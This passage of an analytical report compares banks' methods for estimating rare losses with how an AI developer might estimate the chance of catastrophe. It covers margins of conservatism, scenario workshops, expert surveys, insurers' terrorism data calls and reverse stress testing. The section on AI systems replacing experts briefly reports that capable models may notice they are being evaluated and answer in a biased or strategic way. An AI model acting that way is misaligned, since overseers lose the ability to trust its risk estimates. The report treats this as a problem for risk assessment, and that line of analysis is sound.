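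Linked borrowers tend to default together in bad years, so most years can have few or no defaults even when the average default rate is high. If 800 independent borrowers each had a 1.31 per cent chance of default, the bank would expect about ten defaults a year, and the chance of a year with none would be less than 1 in 30,000. With the correlation that Pluto and Tasche assumed, that chance is 1 in 20. One year without defaults is therefore much weaker evidence of a low average rate when borrowers are linked.

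More years of data help because economic conditions change. When Pluto and Tasche assumed five years without a default, and a correlation between years that weakened as the years got further apart, the bound at 95 per cent confidence fell from 1.31 to 0.16 per cent. That is still about twice the bound they would have got by treating all 4,000 borrower-years as independent.

An AI developer's model-years may be linked much more closely than a bank's borrowers. Two of its models might use the same safeguards and face the same attackers, and the same trick might defeat both. If a catastrophe would occur in all four model-years or in none, they would amount to a single observation, and the bound at 95 per cent confidence would be 95 per cent. The true bound is between 52.7 and 95 per cent. For the same reason, the developer would need at least 2,995 model-years.

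### Three kinds of margin

A bound based on a clean record covers only the uncertainty from having few observations. In 2017 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts common rules for banks, set out a broader method in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures*. PD is the probability of default, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of a loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults.

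A bank first lists the faults in its estimate and corrects those it can. A correction may raise or lower the figure, and the result is the bank's best estimate. The bank then adds a margin of conservatism for the uncertainty that remains, in three categories:

- Category A is for identified faults in data and method, such as missing default dates or outside data that may not represent the bank's own borrowers.
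- Category B is for changes in the bank's practices or its environment, such as looser lending standards or a new insolvency law.
- Category C is for general estimation error, the statistical uncertainty that remains even with sound data and an unchanged environment.

If the best estimate of a default probability is 0.50 per cent and the margins are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15 percentage points, the bank would use 0.80 per cent. The EBA requires the bank to list each category separately in its internal reports. The bank may reduce the first two margins, and eventually remove them, once it has repaired the faults behind them, but the third must always be greater than zero.

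Banks still have no agreed way to size these margins, so an AI developer that copied the three categories would still need a method for putting numbers on them. In a discussion paper on simplifying the rules, the EBA (2026) reported that banks calculate the category C margin in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. For low-default portfolios, it added, the methods can give "counterintuitive or overly conservative results". The EBA is considering a more standard method for category C. For the other two categories, it may offer a simpler option for cases in which a bank would struggle to measure each fault or might count one twice.

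### Which errors in an AI estimate can a margin cover?

The developer's estimate of 1 in 1,000 already contains a margin, because the developer multiplied the highest values it considered plausible. Suppose its best guesses are half as high: five serious attempts a year, a 5 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, a 2.5 per cent chance that such an attempt is carried out and a 1 per cent chance that the attack passes the SB 53 threshold. Their product is about 6 in 100,000, or 1 in 16,000. The margin is therefore a factor of 16, but a reader who sees only the final estimate cannot tell how large it is or that it exists.

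The Federal Reserve's *Applying the Requirement for Conservatism to the Parameters in the Advanced Approaches* (2013), a bulletin known as BCC 13-5, addresses this kind of stacking. A bank does not have to add a margin at every step if the result would be excessive, but the overall margin should account for all the weaknesses together. Following the EBA's sequence, the developer would start again from 1 in 16,000, correct what it can, and then add margins it can explain.

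General estimation error (category C) is the easiest to handle when the input is a count. Suppose the 5 per cent comes from a test in which 10 of 200 attempts got past the safeguards. Pluto and Tasche's method, which they extended to portfolios with a few defaults, gives an upper bound of about 8.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The developer can justify a margin of about 3.4 percentage points, and more testing would shrink it.

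Nothing comparable exists for inputs that come from expert judgement. If nine experts put the chance that a completed attack passes the threshold at between 0.5 and 2 per cent, the developer could use the highest answer as a precaution. The range shows how far the experts disagree, but all nine may have relied on the same few historical attacks, in which case it does not show how far they could all be wrong.

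Some faults in data and method (category A) need correcting before any margin is added. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although this is rarely justified. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked. Suppose the experts who supplied the 2.5 per cent were thinking of all attempts, not just those that get past the safeguards, and that one attempt in five comes from a skilled group. Skilled groups have a 15 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards and an 8.5 per cent chance of then carrying out the attack. For everyone else the chances are 2.5 and 1 per cent. The averages are still 5 and 2.5 per cent, and multiplying them gives 0.125 per cent. But the true chance that an attempt gets through both stages is 0.275 per cent, because skilled groups do better at both. This correction multiplies the best estimate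 by 2.2, to about 14 in 100,000. The developer can then add a margin if it is unsure how strong the link is.

A more serious fault in category A is that the risk model may leave out some routes to catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. To size a margin for the missing scenarios, the developer would need to know how likely they are, in which case it could include them in the estimate. Without that knowledge, it would have no more reason to double its estimate than to multiply it by 20. It would have the same problem sizing a margin for the chance that the whole argument behind the estimate is wrong.

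Meyer (2026), who works at the German bank DZ Bank, describes a similar limit in *Model Risk in Credit Portfolio Models*. Meyer took a simple credit model and replaced its fixed values for the probability of default, the share of a loan lost after default and the correlation between borrowers with ranges. The loss that the portfolio would exceed once in a thousand years rose from 3.87 to 5.74 per cent of the amount lent. But the ranges could not show whether the model had the right mathematical form. To check that, Meyer suggested comparing it with a different kind of model, such as one in which losses spread from one borrower to another.

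Category B, changes in practice or environment, divides in a similar way. The EBA includes here the effects of decisions a bank has already taken that do not yet show in its data. A developer that plans to give its AI model new tools next month can run trials to see how much the tools would help an attacker. Until the results arrive, it can add a margin based on the largest effect its experts think plausible. It has no such basis for setting a margin for tricks that attackers have not yet invented, and its older evidence may go out of date within months.

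### When a margin misleads

In the attachment to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC explained why a cautious-looking figure may not be cautious. If a bank has the wrong distribution of losses, even an extreme point on that distribution may be too low. The developer's 1 in 1,000 could be too low for the same reason. Suppose its four factors describe only outside attackers, and there is also a 1 in 200 yearly chance that an employee helps someone cause a catastrophe. The true total is then more than five times the developer's supposed maximum, even though the developer chose the highest plausible value for every factor.

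The two agencies wanted a bank that calls an output conservative to define and measure what it means by that, but they did not conclude that banks should give up margins. They suggested sensitivity analysis as one way to demonstrate conservatism. The developer could meet the agencies' request by saying its figure is cautious about outside attackers but makes no allowance for employees. That claim would be narrower, but a validator could check it.

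A margin can also push a result in the wrong direction. In the cyber study's ransomware scenario, the baseline was 200 attempts per gang. A cautious analyst might prefer 400, the highest of the researchers' three estimates, because more attempts mean more damage. But if experts estimate that a gang using AI would make 450 attempts, AI adds 250 attempts to a baseline of 200 and only 50 to a baseline of 400. The higher baseline therefore gives a much lower estimate of the risk the AI model adds. A low baseline is the cautious choice for that estimate, so the developer has to decide what it is estimating before choosing the direction of a margin.

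Regulators were also concerned that banks would add a margin and stop there. The Federal Reserve and OCC called conservatism a useful tool but "not an excuse to avoid improving models". In its 2013 bulletin, the Federal Reserve described conservatism as a temporary measure while a bank collects better data. It also complained that some banks had been cautious about certain weaknesses while overlooking others. A bank needs less evidence for a margin than for the estimate itself, but it has to show that the margin is reasonable given the uncertainty.

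The word "temporary" fits poorly when the events almost never happen. According to a footnote in the bulletin, overcoming the lack of data may be infeasible for portfolios with extremely few defaults. An AI developer has the same problem, but it can still improve its safeguard tests within weeks, so it has good reason to keep the margin for those tests separate from the rest.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects banks to follow the EBA's guidelines and further limits when a safety margin can make up for a model's flaws. Under the PRA's *Internal Ratings Based (IRB) approaches*, a bank with a risk model covering medium-sized companies in several countries must demonstrate that the model ranks borrowers correctly and predicts default rates in each country. If the bank cannot, the model is unlikely to comply "regardless of any apparent conservatism". No current estimate of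 AI catastrophe could pass a similar test, however large its safety margin.

Margins can also be too large. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that excessive conservatism can lead users to discount a model's output. If a developer could release an AI model only when the 95 per cent bound was below 1 in 1,000, it could not release even the spelling checker until 2,995 model-years had passed. Staff would soon look for a way around such a rule. Jackson and colleagues suggest matching the estimate to the decision. Deciding whether a risk has crossed a limit may require an upper bound, while a lower bound or a rough direction may be enough for choosing which safeguard to improve first. Publishing only the most cautious figure makes it harder to choose a safeguard, because the factor with the largest margin may look like the largest source of risk.

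The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies have dropped these warnings from their main guidance on models for US banks. The current guidance, SR 26-2, mentions only "overlays" and adjustments to a model's output. It does not list the 2013 bulletin among the documents it replaces.

### Reporting the margin separately

The most useful thing an AI developer can take from banks is the way they report a margin. Suppose the developer starts with its corrected best estimate of 14 in 100,000 and gives each margin its own line:

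| Part of the estimate | Per 100,000 model-years | Reason | When the developer may reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 14 | Best guesses, corrected for the link between skill and success | When new evidence changes an input |
| Category A margin | 14 | Testers had one week, and attackers with months might succeed twice as often | After longer tests |
| Category B margin | 7 | New tools might make a successful attack half as likely again | After a trial with the tools |
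| Category C margin | 9 | The safeguard test had only 200 attempts | As the number of attempts grows |
| Total | 44 | | |
| Routes to catastrophe left out | No figure | Nobody has estimated them | After someone adds them to the risk model |

The total is about 1 in 2,300, so the developer could still say "at most 1 in 1,000" for the routes it has considered. A validator could now dispute each line. For example, a specialist might say that attackers with months to spare would succeed five times as often as the testers, rather than twice as often. That change would raise the category A margin from 14 to 55 and the total to about 85.

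The validator should also question adding the three margins together. The EBA tells banks to do this, but the developer's factors multiply, so errors in several of them would compound. If all three problems were as bad as the table allows, the chance would be about 69 in 100,000, rather than the 44 given by addition. Meyer found the same pattern in the credit model, where uncertainty in all three inputs together raised the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. The developer could avoid the problem by calculating the combined figure directly and using the separate lines to explain it.

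Listing the margins on separate lines also makes it harder to lower the total for convenience. If the developer wants to halve the category A margin shortly before a release, the EBA's rule would first require it to repair the fault, so the validator can ask for the results of the longer tests. If the developer has not run them, the margin stays at 14.

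## Can expert scenarios stand in for missing catastrophes?

The developer's table of margins has no figure on the line for routes to catastrophe that nobody has estimated. Banks had the same gap for losses they had never suffered, such as a huge fraud by one of their own traders, and tried to fill it with expert scenarios.

### How banks put numbers on losses they had never suffered

Under Basel II, a bank could use its own risk model to calculate its capital for operational risk, an option called the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA). Banks using the AMA had to combine four kinds of information: their own losses, losses at other institutions, expert scenarios, and evidence about their business and controls. *Scenario Analysis*, a textbook chapter on the method, quotes the scenario rule, which required experienced managers and risk specialists to give reasoned assessments of "plausible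 severe losses".

Banks' own loss records were not enough because a few huge losses made up much of the total. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses, worth €59.6 billion, from 119 banks. The 20 largest losses made up almost 30 per cent of that amount, and at least 99 of the banks had none of them in their own records.

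Suppose a bank holds a workshop on dishonest traders. Its risk staff first collect the bank's own trading errors, reports of frauds elsewhere and recent audit findings. They then meet the head of trading and the people who settle trades, and agree on a scenario in which a trader hides losses for 18 months behind fictitious deals. The facilitator asks how often the bank should expect such a fraud, and how much an ordinary one and a very bad one would cost. The group estimates one fraud every 40 years, with one in ten costing more than €150 million. These estimates imply a 1 in 400 chance each year of losing more than €150 million this way.

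Well-known biases can distort these answers. People judge an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind, so a scandal in last month's news can raise the estimate. They also tend to stay close to the first number anyone mentions. The head of trading also has a reason to estimate low, because a high figure could increase the capital the bank sets aside for the trading desk.

For these reasons, someone outside the workshop should challenge the result. If 30 similar banks have suffered five such frauds between them in 20 years, that is one per 120 bank-years, a third of the rate the workshop chose. The reviewer can then ask whether this bank's controls are weaker than its competitors' or the workshop overestimated the rate. The bank then combines the scenarios with its loss records, typically using the records for common losses and the scenarios for rare ones. It simulates many possible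 years to find the annual loss it would exceed in one year out of a thousand.

In the 2008 exercise, 65 banks submitted 9,687 scenarios, and the median bank used 115. At many banks, scenarios above €10 million outnumbered actual losses of that size by about 20 to 1. The Basel Committee found that, at AMA banks, the scenarios and the loss records implied broadly consistent frequencies of large losses, but that comparison works only for sizes of loss that banks have already suffered.

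The typical bank expected a loss above €88 million once in 100 years and one above €194 million once in 1,000 years. The loss threshold that was ten times rarer was therefore only about 2.2 times as high. A bank that misjudged the frequency of its worst losses by a factor of ten might misjudge the capital it needed by a factor of only about two. An AI developer that claims a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is reporting the frequency itself, so the same mistake would make its estimate wrong by the full factor of ten.

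### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the approach

In *Operational Risk* (2011), its guidelines for the AMA, the Basel Committee still expected banks' practices to converge on a narrower range. In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), it proposed replacing the AMA with a standard formula. The committee blamed the AMA's complexity and the wide range of banks' modelling practices. These had made capital calculations more variable and harder to compare, and had eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios.

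The 2008 exercise had already found large differences. One way to compare banks is to divide each one's capital for operational risk by the number of losses of at least €100,000 it suffers in a year:

| Region | Typical AMA bank (€ million per loss) | Typical bank using simpler methods (€ million per loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 12.5 | 19.7 |
| North America | 15.4 | 21.1 |
| Australia | 21.1 | 30.8 |
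| Japan | 87.0 | 213.7 |
| All regions | 16.9 | 28.9 |

The Basel Committee attributed the high Japanese figures to those banks' limited experience of losses. In every region with both AMA banks, which used their own risk models, and non-AMA banks, the AMA banks held less capital for each large loss. That could mean their models were more accurate, or that they had found ways to get lower numbers. AMA banks were also generally larger and kept more complete records of losses, which would lower the ratio of capital to large losses without any error in their models.

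These figures cover the whole approach, so they don't show how much of the variation came from scenarios. But banks had wide latitude in how they used scenarios. The number and size of scenarios varied greatly from bank to bank, partly because some banks relied on them much more than others. If experts at one bank's workshop put the chance of a severe fraud at 1 in 400 and experts at a similar bank's workshop put it at 1 in 100, neither bank has the records to prove the other wrong, but the first may hold less capital.

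AI developers would face the same temptation if a regulator let them release models based on their own scenario estimates.

### What 272 AI experts estimated

Researchers can ask a large outside panel instead of relying on each developer's own staff. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

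For each kind of risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to something less tangible on a comparable scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once for business as usual and once on the assumption that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

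| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

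The intervals describe how much the average might have changed if the researchers had recruited different experts of the same kind. If such experts tend to overestimate, a larger survey of them would narrow the interval without reducing the error.

Recruitment makes that a real possibility. The researchers invited 826 people by direct email or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. The researchers acknowledge that people who worry about AI are probably more likely to take such jobs and to volunteer for such a survey. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Most of the panel (79 per cent) came from Europe or North America.

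A validator would also question how the researchers obtained and combined the answers. The published figures are averages, which a few very high answers can dominate. If nine experts say 2 per cent and one says 90 per cent, the average is 10.8 per cent. The experts did disagree sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The answer format may also have raised the figures. Someone with no idea how to answer might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20 per cent on catastrophe.

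The definition also combines very different events. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, and so does a pandemic that kills a million people. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

Even if the survey figures were exactly right, they could not confirm or refute the developer's claim of 1 in 1,000. A 21.5 per cent chance over five years is about 4.7 per cent a year, if the yearly chance is constant, and it covers every AI model in the world. Dividing the yearly chance equally among ten frontier models gives about 1 in 200 per model-year, and dividing it among 100 models gives about 1 in 2,000. The developer's claim also uses the SB 53 threshold, which is far lower than the survey's, so more events would count. The researchers describe the results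 as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

### Pricing an attack that has never happened

Each expert in the survey had to imagine a catastrophe before judging how likely it was, and two experts who gave the same answer may have had different events in mind. The US Treasury avoids this problem when it asks insurers about terrorism, because it describes the event for them.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers had little experience to help them price terrorism cover. Under a 2002 law, they must offer this cover to businesses, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Each year the Treasury collects data from insurers in a "data call", which includes an invented attack for them to price. Every data call has used a new scenario, according to the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal.

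The US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) sets out a scenario in which a hijacked cargo plane explodes over a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, at 11 a.m. on 10 June 2025. The form gives the explosion's coordinates and size. Property within 100 metres is a total loss, property 100 to 300 metres away loses half its value, and property 300 to 500 metres away loses a quarter. At the same time, a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider, which restores a quarter of its services after 18 hours and the last quarter after a week.

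This much detail makes the calculation fairly mechanical. An insurer that covers $200 million of property in the inner zone and $400 million in each of the others would have $500 million of damage before fire losses. Lost business from the cloud failure is harder to estimate, but every insurer starts from the same outage.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose a similar exercise for AI. They report that the Treasury has made participation compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and that at least 90 per cent respond. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. They acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than a terrorist attack and could set off other catastrophes. But they argue that its effects, such as a widespread cyber failure, would often resemble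 events insurers already know how to price.

That argument is reasonable for the size of a loss, but it doesn't help estimate the chance of one. The Treasury does not ask insurers how likely the attack in Ashburn is, so the existing data call is a precedent only for estimating the size of losses.

That half could still be useful to the AI developer, because one of the four factors in its estimate depends on the size of the damage. The developer assumed that 2 per cent of completed attacks would pass the SB 53 threshold. Suppose insurers priced 50 fully described attacks and found that four would cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer would then have some evidence for using 8 per cent instead, which would raise its estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250. But the 8 per cent figure would hold only if the 50 invented attacks resembled the ones people would carry out.

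### Separating the story from the probability

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to probabilities. It divides catastrophic events into three classes: events people have observed, events they have imagined but not observed, and events nobody has imagined. Records cover only the first class. "Dark speculation" is meant to move events from the third class to the second, where analysts can estimate them.

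In one procedure, an agency writes a detailed account of a single catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates the catastrophe's probability and the loss it would cause. The underwriters also track real events. The agency combines their estimates into a running total, publishes the account with the revised figures, and then writes another account.

A scenario that has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and would cost $20 billion adds $20 million to the expected yearly loss. Suppose an analyst who doesn't take part in such exercises has a 25 per cent chance of thinking of the scenario anyway. On average, that analyst will count $5 million of the expected loss and miss $15 million. Carpenter and colleagues use this kind of calculation to show that analysts who do not speculate will underestimate risk.

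However, the calculation assumes that the underwriters' figure is correct. If the true yearly chance were 1 in 10,000, the scenario should add only $2 million. The average estimate of the analyst who usually overlooked it, $5 million, would then be closer than the underwriters' $20 million. The paper allows for errors in the estimated losses, since there is no real catastrophe to check them against. But it assumes that these errors average to zero, which they would not if all the underwriters shared a misconception.

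The main safeguard against exaggeration is having different people write the scenario and estimate its probability, since people who have spent weeks making a story convincing are badly placed to judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues argue that independent underwriters can approach the story sceptically and give it a low probability. In their mathematics, this corrects the estimate if underwriters judge probabilities more precisely as the imagined disaster gets larger. That is an assumption about how underwriters behave, and a frightening enough story might make their judgments less precise.

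A more detailed scenario makes the loss easier to estimate but the probability harder. An explosion at one set of coordinates at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening. To give a useful probability, an underwriter has to decide which group of events the scenario represents, such as plane attacks on those data centres, on any data centres or on any important building. Two underwriters could agree about the world and still give probabilities that differ a hundredfold because they chose different groups. The bank in the workshop avoided this problem by asking about all frauds of one kind, and anyone running dark speculation would need to define the group just as clearly.

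Detail also helps identify ways to prevent a disaster, whatever its probability. Carpenter and colleagues want each account to include at least one point at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. If an imagined attacker buys restricted laboratory supplies, for example, the authorities can consider watching for such purchases whether the yearly chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

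Some possible events will remain unimagined however many scenarios experts write. Writers tend to produce variations on familiar disasters, and a team with a long list of scenarios may become too confident that the list is complete. Each new scenario would move some risk in the developer's table from the line without a figure to the lines with figures, but nobody would know how much risk remained in the line without a figure.

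### How accurate are such estimates?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. An organiser can test this with questions that have answers within months, such as whether an AI model will reach a certain test score by March. If a forecaster gives 29 unrelated events a 10 per cent chance each and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because accurate forecasts would produce that result less than 5 per cent of the time. For events with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the same test would take 2,995 questions, which is also the number of event-free model-years the developer needed.

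Calibration questions can identify people who are careless with ordinary probabilities, but they can't establish that anyone is good at estimating very small ones. An expert who accurately predicts test scores in March may still have poor judgement about mass harm in 2030.

According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in long-range forecasting, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people who have done unusually well on forecasting questions. The survey also compared its results with those of forecasting tournaments, including the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Tournament estimates of catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The survey's highest figure, 21.5 per cent, is about 60 times the top of that range.

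Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because the tournament organisers set a much higher bar for catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The published figures don't show how much of the gap would remain if both groups had answered the same question. The survey also reports that its results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. Even a tenfold difference would be large for a developer deciding between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

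Either group could be closer to the truth. Specialists may understand dangers that generalists miss, or may have chosen their field because they already feared a catastrophe. Superforecasters have a better record, but on questions about more ordinary events. At the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues, some participants thought that well-calibrated generalists could match specialists on certain tasks, but it remained an open question whether generalists could judge, for instance, how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

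The survey's five-year period ends in late 2030, but the estimates may still be hard to score then. Suppose 18 of the risks each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance of five years without any catastrophe would be about 15 per cent, so that outcome would count against the experts' estimates. If all 18 depended on a single cause, the chance would be 90 per cent, and the same outcome would be little evidence against them. According to the survey paper, the risks are probably linked, but the experts were not asked for the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs. People may also disagree about whether some of the events have happened, since a collapse of democracy is harder to establish than a number of deaths.

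### Can AI systems replace the experts?

To save time, the cyber study described earlier used a language model instead of human experts for most of its scenarios. A developer could repeat such an exercise every week at little cost.

Jackson and colleagues find the evidence for simulating experts promising but incomplete. In some studies, simulated estimates correlated strongly with those of human experts or with known answers. Capstick and colleagues showed that language models can supply useful starting probabilities for statistical predictions, for example in medicine, and that specialists can improve these probabilities by adding what they know in plain language. In cybersecurity, Quarks and colleagues found that simulated experts gave consistent estimates that moved in plausible directions. But nobody has shown that these estimates are accurate in absolute terms.

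A language model's estimates can correlate strongly with those of human experts and still be too far from them to use in a risk estimate. If the experts give three attacks chances of 1, 2 and 4 per cent, and the model gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 per cent, the correlation is perfect. The model would be useful for deciding which attack to prevent first, but a risk estimate based on its figures would be ten times lower than one based on the experts' figures.

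Selby and colleagues, also cited by Jackson and colleagues, found that different language models gave inconsistent answers and favoured situations that are common in their training data, which unprecedented catastrophes are not. Asking one language model to play five experts does not produce five independent opinions, because all five draw on the same training.

A more basic problem is that the system giving the estimate may be the one under assessment, or a closely related one. An AI model that doesn't recognise one of its own dangerous abilities would leave that danger out of its estimate. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable systems may become aware that they are being evaluated, which could make their answers biased or even strategic. Such a bias would be hard to detect without catastrophes to compare the answers with.

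Using another company's AI model would avoid direct self-assessment, but that model may have learned from much of the same text. A better safeguard is to test simulated experts on questions whose answers are not public, such as how much AI helped beginners in unpublished trials. The developer could also use simulated experts mainly to criticise human estimates. An overlooked route to catastrophe is worth investigating even if a simulated expert points it out, and a person can check whether it is plausible.

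### What an AI developer could borrow

To better support its assumption that 2 per cent of completed attacks would pass the SB 53 threshold, the developer could hire writers to describe 20 attacks in detail and state which group of possible attacks each one represents. A separate panel of specialists and superforecasters would first answer practice questions, so that the developer could see who was well calibrated. Working alone, each panel member would then estimate the chance of passing the threshold and write down their reasons. Finally, the members would read one another's reasons and revise their estimates.

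Experts' written reasons would give a validator much more to check than a bare estimate of 2 per cent. If one expert's figure depended on hospitals having backup systems, the validator could find out whether they do. If the specialists had all relied on the same historical attack, the validator could see that from their reasons. A later reviewer could also see which estimates a new discovery had undermined.

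The panel might still disagree. A median of 4 per cent from the specialists would give the developer an estimate of 1 in 500, while a median of 0.5 per cent from the superforecasters would give 1 in 4,000. Even if both groups had followed the procedure perfectly, there would be too few completed attacks on record to show which was right. As with risk models that disagree, the developer should report both estimates and check whether its decision would be the same under either. If it would release the AI model at 1 in 4,000 but not at 1 in 500, the decision depends on which group it believes.

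A regulator comparing developers would also have to avoid the problem that ended the AMA. It could follow the Treasury's example and write the scenarios itself, then have one independent panel judge them for every developer. All the estimates could still be wrong by the same factor, but no developer could lower its estimate by choosing milder scenarios or more optimistic experts.

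## What does starting from the catastrophe and working backwards reveal?

Experts can judge only the routes to catastrophe that a scenario writer has thought of. In a reverse stress test, analysts start with the catastrophe and work backwards to find routes that lead to it.

### How banks came to test for failure

An ordinary stress test calculates what a bank would lose in a chosen scenario, such as a recession in which house prices fall by a quarter. As Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for Microsoft, the regulator typically writes the scenario, the bank provides the data and the regulator runs its own model. A bank that would end up too weak usually has to increase its capital.

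Working backwards gives a useful answer only if the scenario is well chosen. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* reported that when banks tested the risk that a trading partner would fail, they typically changed one factor at a time, and not by enough. In some tests, banks also assumed that they could keep selling complex securities throughout a crisis, or that sales would stop only briefly.

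In the same document, from May 2009, the Basel Committee also told banks to run reverse stress tests. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) quote the definition in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*. The bank starts from a known outcome, such as insolvency or a breach of the capital rules, and asks "what events could lead to such an outcome for the bank". The aim was to uncover hidden risks and how they interact. The committee replaced the 2009 document with its *Stress testing principles* (2018), but still recognises reverse stress testing as a method.

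The PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015) requires a UK bank to test its business plan "to failure". The bank must identify a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure is unacceptably high, the bank must act to prevent or reduce it. Its board or senior managers must approve the test at least once a year.

The European Central Bank (ECB) chose the same approach for its 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk. It planned to ask 110 banks which geopolitical events could reduce their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. One bank might reach that point because a blocked sea route ruins the shipping companies it lends to, and another because a foreign government seizes its branches. A single scenario for all the banks would probably miss at least one of these events.

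### The search for the most plausible route

A bank can state this search mathematically if it has two things. One is a loss function, L(s), which gives the loss in any scenario s. The other is a probability distribution, f(s), which describes how plausible each scenario is. In an ordinary stress test, the bank picks s and calculates L(s). In a reverse stress test, it picks a loss ℓ and solves this problem:

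find the s that maximises f(s), subject to L(s) ≥ ℓ

Suppose a bank's losses depend on a rise in interest rates (x) and a fall in property prices (y), each measured in standard deviations from normal conditions. The two factors are independent, each follows the standard bell curve, and the loss in millions of dollars is 3x + 4y. The bank wants to find the most plausible combination of x and y that would lose it $15 million.

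The plausibility of any pair of values is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from normal conditions (x = 0, y = 0) and falls as that distance grows. The most plausible point on the line 3x + 4y = 15 is therefore the nearest one, which is 15 / √(3² + 4²), or 3, standard deviations away. The shortest path to the line moves x and y in the ratio 3 to 4, which gives x = 1.8 and y = 2.4.

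| Route to a $15 million loss | x | y | Distance from normal | Plausibility compared with the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Property prices alone | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 | about 1/13 |
| Interest rates alone | 5 | 0 | 5 | about 1/3,000 |

A bank that tested each factor separately, with a shock of three standard deviations, would find losses of $9 million and $12 million. It might conclude that it was safe from a loss of $15 million, although smaller shocks to both factors at once would cause a loss that large.

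To find the chance of losing $15 million, the bank has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that cause such a loss, which here total about 1 in 741. Looking only at the most plausible route isn't enough because it is a single scenario.

Both answers depend on the distribution. Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, point out that a 30 per cent fall in US share prices would probably affect other markets too. If x and y had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of losing at least $15 million would rise to about 1 in 146. If they were independent but followed a Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values than the bell curve, the most plausible route would be about x = 0.2 and y = 3.6. The bank would then worry almost entirely about property, even though its loss function had not changed.

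Once a loss function is defined, a computer can search for the scenarios that lead to catastrophe. In *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, Grigat and Caccioli (2017) searched for the smallest shocks that would cause a given loss across 44 large European banks, accounting for how one bank's losses spread to its lenders. The more the banks had lent to one another relative to their own capital, the smaller the shocks needed to be. Grigat and Caccioli consider it a major advantage that the search finds the most dangerous scenarios automatically, without experts to choose them. But it can find only scenarios that the loss function can represent. Every scenario in their study was a fall in the value of assets outside the banking network, so the search could not have found a software failure that stopped payments.

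The results also depend on how failure is defined. The ECB's three-point fall would take a bank with a capital ratio of 15 per cent down to 12 per cent. Hurlin and colleagues present their formula as a counterpart to the ECB's test, but it subtracts 3 per cent of the ratio instead of three percentage points, which leaves the same bank at 14.55 per cent. A search for scenarios that lead to 14.55 per cent would find much milder events than the ECB intended.

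### What is missing for AI

The SB 53 threshold gives an AI developer a definition of failure, but the developer still lacks the other two ingredients.

No agreed loss function converts an AI model's abilities, its users' intentions and the state of the world's defences into deaths or dollars. The units are also disputed. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two researchers in the Federal Reserve system, argue in a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, that there is no defensible way to convert between leaked customer records, dollars and rule breaches. The SB 53 threshold avoids part of this problem by setting separate limits for deaths and dollars, but it does not specify which conditions would lead to losses of either kind.

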